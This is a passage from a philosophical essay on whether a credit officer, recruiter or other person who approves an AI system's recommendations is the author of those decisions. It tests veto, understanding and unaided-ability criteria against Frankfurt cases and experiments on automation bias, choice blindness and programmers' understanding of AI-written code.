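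The definition also needs a condition about knowledge. Naumov and Tao describe Alice holding a long and a short straw so that Bob can't tell which is which. Bob could have prevented the outcome by choosing the other straw, but it would be odd to blame him. They therefore follow earlier writers in requiring that a person *know* the strategy. The credit officer knows how to prevent a refusal, because she only has to click "approve". But she may not know how to prevent a *mistaken* refusal, since she would have to know which recommendations are wrong. Under the veto test, every refusal can therefore count as hers even if she isn't responsible for the mistaken ones.

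### Frankfurt's argument

These papers credit Harry Frankfurt with the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. Frankfurt stated the principle in his 1969 article "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" in order to reject it.

He began with the case of a man who decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Somebody then threatens the man with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he goes ahead for the reasons he already had. Even if he couldn't have resisted the threat, it doesn't excuse him, because it isn't why he acted.

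Frankfurt then described a case in which resistance is impossible. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will make him do it, but only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do it, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there. Frankfurt concluded that a circumstance can make an action unavoidable without playing any part in bringing it about, and that such a circumstance has no bearing on responsibility. He proposed that a person is excused if he acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

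The same kind of case can be built for outcomes as well as actions. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives a version in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The paper concludes that causal models make the structure of such cases entirely unproblematic. Smith dies if Jones poisons him or if Black's plan goes ahead, and the plan goes ahead only if Jones doesn't poison him. Jones did poison him, so the poison killed Smith and Black's plan never went ahead. It is not paradoxical that Jones caused a death he had no power to prevent.

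### A lock that never closes

We can construct a software version of Frankfurt's case. Suppose that the bank adds a lock to the officer's screen. She can still click either button, but if she approves anyone whom the system has marked for refusal, the lock cancels her approval and sends a refusal letter. On Monday she gets the file of the applicant with three defaults. She reads it, refuses him, and only then sees that the system recommended the same, so the lock does not intervene. On Tuesday the engineers remove the lock, and she refuses an identical applicant in the same way.

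Under the veto test, she is the author of Tuesday's refusal but not Monday's, although she read, thought and did the same things on both days. A colleague with no lock on his screen signs whatever appears, yet the test counts him as the author of every decision he signs.

Monday's refusal shows that a person can author a decision without the power to refuse. This doesn't strictly refute the view, which claims only that the power is enough, but it removes much of the reason to believe it. If a lock that never operates can't stop a careful officer from authoring a decision, it is hard to see how a power to refuse that is never used can make a careless colleague the author of one.

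Defenders of the principle have several replies. Margery Naylor argued in 1984 that Jones is responsible for doing the thing *on his own*, which he could have avoided by making Black step in. Likewise, the officer could not have prevented a refusal on Monday, but she could have prevented *her* refusal by clicking "approve" and leaving the rest to the lock. Philosophers call such leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom", and critics find them too slight to matter. The officer's alternative is more substantial, because the lock controls the letters but not her judgement. She can conclude that the applicant deserves a loan and act on that conclusion. But relying on this alternative makes the veto worthless as a safeguard, because an officer whose approvals never take effect still has complete power over her own clicks, and any bank could grant her that without losing anything.

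David Widerker and others have raised a dilemma about how Black knows when to step in. If he relies on a sign that settles what Jones will decide, anyone who thinks responsibility requires an open choice will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't settle it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Alfred Mele and David Robb answered with a case that needs no sign. In their case, a process already running in a man's brain will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he reaches it by himself at that same moment, as he does. Whether or not their answer succeeds, the dilemma barely affects the bank's lock, which responds only after the officer clicks and so doesn't need to predict her decision.

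David Copp gives a further reply based on blame. We blame people for failing to do what they ought to have done, and nobody ought to do the impossible. So if Monday's refusal had been unfair, it would be wrong to blame the officer for the applicant's not getting a loan, because she had no way to get him one. This seems right to many people who otherwise accept Frankfurt's cases. But it doesn't affect the question of who authored the refusal, which was in fact correct, so nobody deserves blame for it. The power to refuse may be necessary for blame without being what makes a decision someone's own.

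### What people do with a veto

Most officers can reject the AI system's advice but seldom do, so the practical question is whether a veto they almost never use still makes the decision theirs. Several experiments measure how people behave when they are free to reject what an AI system tells them.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant faced seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants typed in their own answers and could always ignore the chatbot, so all of them had a veto.

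When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and gave the correct one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. So they overruled the chatbot in almost 27% of these cases, but this led to a correct answer in only about 20%. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong.

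Some of the 73.2% is probably agreement rather than deference. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and more than half of unaided answers were wrong too. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot changed people's minds, though the average includes puzzles on which they never consulted it.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants immediate feedback, plus 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. This group overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% for the rest. The money and feedback gave them no new power over their answers, so the others had the same veto but used it less often. A defender of the veto test would say the same about the officer who clicks through her files. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle still rejected about 20% of the wrong answers, but more than two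 thirds of their rejections produced another wrong answer. A bank that counted only how often its officers rejected the AI's recommendations would miss these errors.

An officer can also refuse to decide, for instance by sending a file back for more documents. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this kind of refusal in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let people decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI system almost always answered incorrectly.

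In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions and those who could consult it declined 6%. A repeat gave 44% and 3%. When the advice appeared on the screen without being requested, as it does for a credit officer, the figures were 35% and 1%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

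Marcoccia and colleagues then paid ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. With a reminder of this beside every question, people with AI declined 8% of questions, up from 2%, and people without it declined 41%, up from 32%. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to withhold an answer. If so, the participants kept their veto in the sense the test requires but stopped seeing occasions to use it.

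Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. The tool's poor quality shows that relying on it was a mistake, but not that it was unreasonable. Someone who expects an AI system to know about films has a reason to stop saying "I don't know" once it has answered. They grant that following AI advice is usually rational, and they have not tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is mostly right.

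In both sets of experiments everyone kept the full range of answers. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) took options away in *Don't blame me*. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, six possible actions appeared and the participant had seven seconds to choose. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Everyone could also reject all the actions.

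The last round ended in a crash whatever the participant chose, and everyone then rated how responsible they felt. People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in every other group. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference between having two, four and six actions. The one-action group also made the best decisions in the earlier rounds, because the available action was always the right one.

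People in that group had a minimal veto, since they could only approve or reject a single action. They rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions. Across all groups, there were 50 rejections in about 2,800 decisions (Faas and colleagues use 44 in their discussion). Rejecting everything could not save the drone, so people hardly had a choice. The result suggests that people don't regard the power to refuse as enough unless refusing gives them a real alternative.

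This evidence is about feelings, though. In the last round, no participant had a strategy that would have prevented the crash, so none was responsible by Naumov and Tao's definition. But those with two or more actions to choose from felt more responsible than those with only one. Much as Frankfurt would expect, they were reacting to having made a choice rather than to any power to change the result.

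### A veto on paper

An employee may have a working override button and still be unable to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about operators, including that they have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system. Operators may hold back because they fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex data.

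The most telling example comes from the Polish employment service, where an algorithm used between 2014 and 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who tested the system with a dummy file would still have concluded that the advisers had a veto.

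In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff could in theory stop a wrong notice and understood enough to do so. But their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without a proper review. It is harder to say whether these staff had a veto. If a strong incentive to agree removes a person's veto, then Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants arguably lacked one too, as does anyone who is tired or in a hurry. It seems better to say that the Robodebt staff had a veto and misused it, while the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides had none.

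The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The auditor's dummy file tests only the first. A defender of the veto test can reasonably require agency as well, so that "could have refused" means "could have refused without suffering for it". Some laws already require that the reviewer have real authority to change the decision. But whether an employee has this agency depends on her manager's temper, her workload and what happened to the last colleague who refused. Requiring agency makes the test more believable but harder to check, and ease of checking was one of its main attractions.

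### When it is rational not to refuse

The EDPS also recommends that an organisation presume a process is automated where operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations. One objection is that heavy reliance may be good judgement. Shaw and Nave say of their own subject that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

Suppose the system is right on 98% of files and the officer, working alone, on 90%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 files, they will disagree on about 116. The system will be right on 98 of these and the officer on 18. She would make 100 mistakes if she always followed her own view and 20 if she always deferred. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should depart from a recommendation only when her chance of being right about that file is above 98%. She may be that confident when she spots a forged payslip, but not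 often.

A low refusal rate is as consistent with a sensible bank officer using a good system as with an officer who has stopped checking its recommendations. An officer who overrides the system in 20 of 1,000 files could be correcting all 20 of its mistakes or adding 20 new ones. The bank would have to plant some bad recommendations to learn which kind of officer it has.

This reply works for the officer who is still looking for the forged payslip. It works less well for someone like the control-room operator at the Israeli dairy, whose best policy was never to refuse. He had a veto, and nobody could criticise him for not using it, but his only real decision was to follow the alert, and he made it once. He is like the dean who hands every question to her committee. She can fairly be held responsible for the results, although the committee weighed the reasons.

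An officer could have equally good reasons to adopt the dairy operator's policy if the system were accurate enough. She could then justify every refusal she signed on the grounds that the system is usually right. That justification would be the same for all 300 applicants and would include nothing specific to any of them.

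## The view that the human must understand and answer for the reasons

Suppose one of the refused applicants asks the credit officer why she turned him down. If she answers only that the system is usually right, he can't object that she has his income wrong or that he paid off his car in March, because her answer didn't mention his income or debts. If she says instead that his repayments would take half his income and the bank doesn't lend above 40%, he can dispute that reason and she can defend it.

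Under the understanding test, a decision belongs to the person who can both give the reasons for it and answer for them. A trainee who reads the file a week later may explain the decision perfectly, but he fails the test because nobody can fairly ask him to defend it. A minister who signs a paper without reading it must answer for it in Parliament, but she also fails because she can only repeat what her officials wrote.

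Much of the test's appeal comes from cases that the difference and veto tests handle badly. An officer who tosses a coin passes the difference test because she changes hundreds of outcomes, and one who signs everything passes the veto test because she keeps a full veto. But neither can point to anything in an applicant's file that led to the decision. The careful officer can do so for all 1,000 files, including the 980 on which the system agreed with her.

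### Acting for reasons

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe proposed in *Intention* (1957) that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully say "I didn't know I was doing that." Anscombe also noted that one action has many descriptions and may be intentional under only some of them. In her example, a man moving his arm is also working a pump, filling a house's water tank and poisoning the people who live there. If he doesn't know about the poison, we can ask why he is pumping but not why he is poisoning them.

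The officer's click can also be described in several ways. She is clearing her queue, following a recommendation, and refusing a loan to a plumber whose income fell because he broke his wrist. If she clicks without reading the application, she can explain why she is clearing her queue, and perhaps why she follows recommendations, but not why she is refusing a man with a broken wrist, because she doesn't know she is doing that.

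Anscombe allowed "for no particular reason" as an answer to her question "Why?" The understanding test is stricter, so it implies that a landlord who turns a tenant away on a whim has not made a decision, though he surely has. A defender of the test can reply that the whim is the landlord's reason, and that he has to answer for how poor it is.

David Shoemaker's article "Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability" (2011) explains what answering involves. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses what she cares about or is committed to. She is answerable for it if others can fairly ask what she thought justified it and why she did it rather than something else. He uses "accountable" much as Porter and colleagues do, but they use "attributable" to cover both attributability and answerability. A woman may go on loving a brother who has treated her terribly while believing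 that she has no reason to. Her love expresses what she cares about, but she can't justify it. Similarly, an officer's habit of trusting screens may be part of her character, so that her signatures express it even though she has made no judgement about any applicant.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set two conditions for moral responsibility. The process that actually led to the action, which they call the mechanism, must respond to reasons, and it must be the agent's own. To check the first condition, we keep the process the same, imagine different reasons, and ask whether the agent would have noticed them and, in at least some cases, acted on them. A process is the agent's own if she has come to see herself as the source of what it produces and as a fair target for praise and blame.

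They designed this account with Frankfurt's cases in mind, so it easily handles the lock on the officer's screen, which played no part in her decision to refuse on Monday. If the file had shown a clean repayment record, reading it would have led her to click "approve".

The officer who defers to the system is a harder case. If the process behind her signature is to sign whatever appears, it ignores nearly everything in the file, and she would still sign if the system missed a forged payslip. If the process includes the software, it responds to many reasons, perhaps better than she would alone. The question is then whether that larger process is her own. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for where one mechanism ends and another begins, a gap that critics often mention. Someone who chose a tool, knows its limits and accepts the blame for its errors has a decent claim to it, as a navigator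 does to her compass, and a stronger claim than an officer whose bank told her to use the software.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) extended these two conditions from people to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more human control than a person pressing a button when a light goes on.

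Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Suppose the bank wants to avoid lending to people who won't repay, and thinks it wrong to penalise anyone for living in a poor district. An engineer can raise the debts listed in an application and check that the recommendation changes. She can then restore the debts, change only the postcode, and check that the recommendation stays the same.

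The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others can hold her responsible for those effects.

At the bank, that person might be the engineer or the head of lending, so the officer needn't understand anything. Both conditions could hold even at a bank with no officer. Meaningful human control is therefore a property of the whole arrangement, and establishing it doesn't settle whether the person who signed a particular refusal was its author.

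### A standard of merit that nobody judged

Walton (2026) argues in *The Decision No One Authored* that even a person in a well-controlled arrangement may leave the most important judgement unmade. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Walton is an independent researcher who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses.

His example is a recruiter whose firm uses a system, built from its own hiring records, to predict which applicants will be "high performers" and rank them. The recruiter decides whom to advance and can override any ranking, and the firm knows who approved each decision. The system follows the firm's stated reasons, and people who understand it stand behind it, so Walton thinks both tracking and tracing hold. But nobody asked whether "high performer", as the system defines it, describes the person the firm should hire. The recruiter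 adopted a definition of merit from data she had never examined. Unlike the problem of the hiring manager who sees only the candidates above a threshold, this one would remain if the recruiter read every application.

Walton concludes that control and authorship are separate. Control is a person's relation to how a system operates, and authorship is her relation to the "evaluative frame", meaning the goals and standards that turn the system's output into a decision. He requires someone to exercise judgement at five points. He also contrasts the recruiter with a physician who uses AI to draft her notes.

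| Point | What someone must judge | The recruiter | The physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | What the system is for | The definition of a high performer came with the tool | An accurate record for the patient's care |
| Standards | What counts as a good output | Nobody decided what a ranking must show before anyone acts on it | Her profession's norms of accuracy and completeness |
| Verification | What to check, and against what | She treats the ranking as evidence in itself | She compares the draft with what happened in the room |
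| Acceptance | Whether this output should take effect | She ratifies the shortlist | Nothing enters the record until she signs |
| Final form | Who stands behind the result | The firm can name her, but she can't answer for the standard | The note goes out under her name |

Walton holds that each point is necessary and that authorship comes in degrees. Someone can settle the ends and standards once, away from where the decisions are made, but a person must verify, accept and stand behind each decision.

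A defender of meaningful human control can object that tracking already covers the recruiter's case, because the system has to follow the *relevant moral* reasons, and a system with a distorted idea of merit doesn't. Walton replies that this objection relies on a better idea of merit, which somebody had to judge to be better. He adds that a standard can be correct without anyone having judged it. A help desk may sort its tickets by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition that nobody disputes, while the operator just takes them in order. A wrong decision can also be a person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The attack is a crime, but it meets both of their conditions and is his decision.

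Walton's most contestable claim is that the judging must actually take place. The recruiter might defend the "high performer" standard very well if asked, but Walton thinks that being ready to defend a standard isn't the same as having judged it. He disagrees here with J. Zeiser, who argued in 2024 that a decision-maker owns a decision if it reflects value judgements that she is in a position to endorse.

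Yet the physician didn't set the standards of her profession either. Walton says that she *adopted* them by entering a practice that holds her to them, while the recruiter's firm merely bought software. The difference is small. If the head of personnel spent an hour thinking about "high performer" and signed a memo adopting it, two of the missing judgements would then exist, even if the recruiter never read the memo and her work didn't change. This makes sense as a test of whether the *firm* authored its hiring decisions, and Walton does allow authorship to be spread over many people, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the recruiter authored hers.

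### The case, the system's reasons and the standard

"Understanding the decision" can mean several things. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires an overseer to have "epistemic access", which covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would follow if she did. It sometimes includes social or moral knowledge, and it needn't be perfect. This list is sensible for someone whose job is to prevent harm, but authorship requires a narrower one, as the plumber's file illustrates.

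The officer might understand any one of three things without the other two. The first is the applicant's *case*, which is that his income fell by a third because he broke his wrist, and he has since gone back to full-time work. The second is the *system's reasons*, which are that its score drops when an applicant's income is falling. The third is the *standard*, which is that the bank refuses anyone with more than a 5% chance of missing three payments in a year.

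She has to understand the case. Without it, as Anscombe's question brought out, she has refused someone but has no reason for refusing *him*.

Whether the officer needs the system's reasons depends on how she uses its recommendation. If she made up her mind before looking at the screen, she doesn't need them. If she relies on the recommendation, she needs to know at least whether it took the wrist into account, or she may correct for it twice or not at all. US rules on medical software include a similar test of whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation for herself. But a full explanation isn't always necessary. A doctor can use a blood test without knowing its chemistry, provided she knows what the result means and how often it is wrong, and she weighs it with other evidence. The officer can treat a score the same way, but only if she has other evidence to weigh it against.

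The officer must know the standard and apply it as her own reason for refusing, but she needn't have chosen it or like it. A judge who thinks a statute too harsh still authors the judgment in which she applies it, and can explain it to the losing side. Walton demands more, because he wants someone to have judged that the standard suits this kind of decision. His demand seems right for the bank but too strong for the officer.

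The test also has difficulty with skilled people. An experienced radiologist may see that a shadow on a scan looks wrong without being able to say what is wrong with it. On a strict reading of the test, she doesn't author her diagnosis, which is hard to believe. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions work better here, since her judgement would change if the scan were different, whether or not she can describe how. Responding to reasons is evidently a different ability from stating them, so if we apply the test by asking people for their reasons, some may state reasons that never influenced them.

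### Defending a choice one didn't make

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For some pairs, he then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of these, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

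Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who mentioned a swap later raised this to no more than 26%. In the remaining cases, participants explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, so they can't have been describing what led to their original choice. Others described the original face, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

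The credit officer could do the same. If an auditor asks about any of her 980 agreements, she can look at the file, find a high debt or a late payment, and sincerely say that she agreed because of it. Her answer would show that the file contains a reason for refusal, but not that she had that reason when she signed.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, cast doubt on whether people are blind to the swaps. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which then showed them a photograph they had not chosen on 8 of 30 trials. They objected to 56% of the swaps. After the researchers told them about the swaps, they picked out 84% from a sheet showing all the pairs, and rarely picked an unmanipulated pair. They objected to or later identified 92% of the swaps. Their pupils also widened at swapped photographs, as pupils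 do when people are surprised, even when they had not objected to the swap.

Swaps were easier to notice in this design than in the card trick, because participants had five seconds to look at each photograph and there were nearly three times as many swaps. The results therefore don't show that the participants in 2005 noticed too. Picking out a swap from a sheet also tests memory, and someone may remember her choice without having spotted the mismatch at the time, though the pupil measurements make that less likely.

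However, this result does little to defend the understanding test. Ten of the 41 participants never objected during the experiment, and nine of those ten said they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of it. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the photographs on the screen. If Grassi and colleagues are right, these people knew what they had chosen and justified something else because the situation seemed to call for it. An officer whose manager expects a reason in every box is in a similar situation.

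*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies the same method to the kind of comparison used as feedback for AI models. Fifty people compared pairs of texts and wrote down why they preferred one, and on certain trials the researchers presented the rejected text as the preferred one. A bank could do this with its own files by returning a few to the officer with her decision reversed and asking her to explain it.

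Someone can also steer a choice by arranging the options beforehand, without swapping anything afterward. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* mentions "forcing", a magician's technique for steering a spectator to a particular card while the spectator reports having chosen freely. A ranked shortlist could have this effect without anyone intending it. A recruiter who takes the top name will find many reasons for the choice in that candidate's application.

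### How well programmers understand code written with AI

Instead of asking people for their reasons, researchers can test what they understand. Programming suits this approach because questions about code have right answers.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports that 52 engineers, mostly junior, had up to 35 minutes to build two features with the library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. All then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished building the features about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

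The engineers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions about the code, and they averaged 86%. With groups this small, the figures are suggestive at best, and the two who asked questions may simply have been keener. Still, after the assistant gave its answer, those two had asked it something like Anscombe's question.

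The quiz covered the library in general, so it measured learning more than understanding of one's own work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe for a web page. One group had an agent that edited the code directly, and the other had a chatbot that offered only short generic examples. Each student then answered questions about the code they had just submitted, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for.

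The agent group wrote more accurate programs but understood them much less well. They did clearly worse on every kind of question except what would happen if a line of the code changed. That is a serious qualification, because knowing how a result depends on its parts is close to what the understanding test is meant to measure. Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. The most awkward result for a test based on the finished work is that novices using the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' code, so the code didn't show who understood it.

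The gap in understanding was smaller when people used a chatbot. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short program alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs for participants to find. Participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone and finished the search 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

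These experiments suggest that people who let an AI system do the work usually understand the result less well, but still understand a fair amount of it. An engineer who scores 50% on a quiz hasn't clearly passed or failed the understanding test. A defender of this view has to say how much understanding is enough, and the amount presumably depends on what the engineer may have to answer for. Someone who submits code for a hospital's infusion pump should be able to explain more of it than someone who submits a game.

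### Reasons that come from an adviser

A natural reply is that reasons don't have to start with the person who acts on them. A judge may accept a barrister's argument, even in the barrister's words, and the judgment is still hers. Most of what people know about medicine or money came from others. If the credit officer reads the system's explanation, finds it convincing and refuses the loan on that ground, the reason becomes hers. Walton agrees that authorship doesn't require originality. On his view, a person can absorb a standard from her culture and still be its author, because others can ask her why she holds it and she can change her mind.

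This seems right, and without it almost nobody would count as the author of anything under the understanding test. But it is hard to distinguish taking over a reason from merely going along with it, and endorsing a reason isn't enough to take it over. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that writers preferred an AI system's version of their opinions to their own 57.8% of the time, although they objected to many of the distortions it introduced. Warning them about these distortions, for instance that AI might make their political opinions seem more extreme, did not reliably change this preference or how often they edited the text. They accepted the paragraphs as expressing their views, even though some of the words expressed a view they would have disowned.

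Fischer and Ravizza's first condition offers a better check. If the officer says that she refused the plumber because of his falling income, we can tell her that his income has recovered. If she reconsiders, the reason affected her decision, but if she immediately finds another reason to refuse him, it probably didn't. This check is also fair to the radiologist, who can pass without putting anything into words.

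The check can still mislead if we make it too late. Grassi and colleagues note earlier reports that people who see a false outcome may later come to prefer it. The officer could therefore invent a reason for a refusal on Tuesday and sincerely hold it by Friday. She would then be ready to answer for the refusal and would drop the reason if it proved wrong. But the refusal didn't rest on that reason when she signed the letter, so the reason can at most make her later decisions hers.

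So she has to weigh the system's reason before she acts on it, and be able to reject it if it is bad. That takes some competence in judging credit. A separate question is whether she must also be able to reach a sound decision, or think of the right options, without the system's help.

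## The view that the human must be able to produce the options unaided

A tourist in a restaurant abroad can't read the menu, so she points to the third line because it is the cheapest, and the waiter brings her tripe. She hardly decided to eat tripe, because she couldn't tell whether the dish was good or what the kitchen could have made that wasn't on the menu. This is so even though she affected what arrived, had a reason for her choice, and could have pointed elsewhere or left.

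Under the unaided-ability test, a person who picks from an AI system's options is much like one who simply accepts its decision, unless she could have come up with suitable options or reached a sound decision without the system. The list limits her choices, so much of the decision has been made before she sees it. If she could have written a decent list herself, she can compare the system's list with her own ideas. If she couldn't, and has nothing else to check it against, she is closer to accepting a decision than to making one.

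Another argument for the view is that users need to know when to set the system aside. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, explain why this is harder with AI than with most equipment. A damaged shovel feels wrong in the hand, and radiologists learn to spot a scan that went wrong because the patient didn't hold his breath, but a wrong recommendation from an AI system usually looks just like a right one. Knowing that the system is usually right doesn't tell the user whether it is right in a particular case. A user who can do the task herself can notice when the recommendation isn't what she expected, which gives her a reason to doubt it.

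*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, raises the possibility that students who routinely hand work to AI weaken the abilities they would need to regulate their use of it. If so, this problem could reinforce itself, because the people with the most reason to put the system aside would be the least likely to notice that they should.

### What she must be able to produce

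The requirement can be more or less strict:

- Same option: she could have produced the option she chose.
- Acceptable option: she could have produced some option good enough to act on.
- Missing option: she could recognise that a good option is missing from the list.

The requirement that the human be able to produce the options unaided is too strict. Suppose a doctor reads a list of possible diagnoses from an AI system, sees a rare disease she would never have thought of, and orders the blood test that confirms it. The diagnosis seems to be hers, but under this requirement it isn't. In general, the requirement denies people authorship in the cases where the system helped them most.

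The acceptable-option requirement is more reasonable. The doctor meets it if she could have come up with a workable plan on her own, such as referring the patient to a specialist. We expect roughly the same of anyone with a professional licence.

The missing-option requirement is weaker still. A diner who can't cook may notice that a menu has no vegetarian dish, because she only needs to know what she wants from a meal.

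Producing an answer and judging one are different abilities. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute, including many who could not have solved it. But *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of reliance on AI, counts as debt any output that a person "could not independently reproduce, verify, or correct".

Conversely, someone can meet the acceptable-option requirement but fail the missing-option one. *PAUSE* (2026) describes novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney. Their designs varied less than those of people who used image search or had no help, and they often copied visual elements from the AI's pictures. They could presumably have had other ideas, but the pictures seem to have kept them from doing so.

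The test also depends on what "could have" means. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that a golfer who misses a short putt may still have been able to hole it. Working alone, the credit officer would get about 100 of her 1,000 files wrong. If the test required that she *would* have got each file right, she would fail it on those 100, and so would not count as the author of the decisions where she needed the system's help. It makes more sense to require only the general competence to judge such files, which she had for all 1,000.

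### Patients, ministers and clients

One objection is that people often choose among options they could not have produced themselves. A patient with a torn knee ligament chooses between surgery and physiotherapy, though she could have devised neither. The choice is still hers, and a surgeon who operated without her consent would wrong her. A minister chooses among pension schemes that her officials designed, and a client chooses whether to settle or go to trial after her lawyer has explained both. If the acceptable-option requirement applied to everyone, few people who took advice would count as making their own decisions.

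A defender can reply that the patient contributes something the surgeon can't, because the right choice depends on how much her knee bothers her and whether she would mind giving up skiing. The bank employs the credit officer for her judgement of credit, so she is closer to the surgeon than to the patient, and we expect surgeons to be able to think of an operation. On this reply, the acceptable-option requirement applies only to people whose part in the decision is to supply the expertise.

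The patient can also get a second opinion, and she can ask what would happen if she did nothing. Officials who favour one scheme sometimes present it between two unworkable ones, and a minister can guard against this by asking somebody outside the department. Neither the patient nor the minister could write the list of options herself, but both can check it against information from another source.

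This reply weakens the view, though. If an independent check is what matters, the officer's own ability is only one way of having it, and a knowledgeable colleague would do as well. A defender could accept this and say that the officer must be able to judge the options herself or readily consult someone who can. That seems right, but it is no longer a test of what she can do unaided. The colleague's opinion would also need to be independent, which it wouldn't be if he had asked the same system.

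### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged the idea of "unaided" thinking in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagine Inga, who wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the museum. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They say that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head.

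If this is right, asking what the officer could do without her system may be like asking what Inga could do without part of her brain. Nobody thinks Inga's decisions belong to someone else because she needs her memory to make them.

Clark and Chalmers counted only some tools as part of the user's mind. In their example, Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without it, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he reads in it. He had also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this was necessary.

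The bank's system is always available at the officer's desk, but the officer who trusts it automatically is the one who clicks through her files. The careful officer examines each recommendation, so by these conditions the system is less a part of her mind. It would be odd for the extended-mind argument to count the people who think least about their decisions as their authors. The system also fails the condition about past acceptance, since the officer has not seen the recommendation for a new applicant before.

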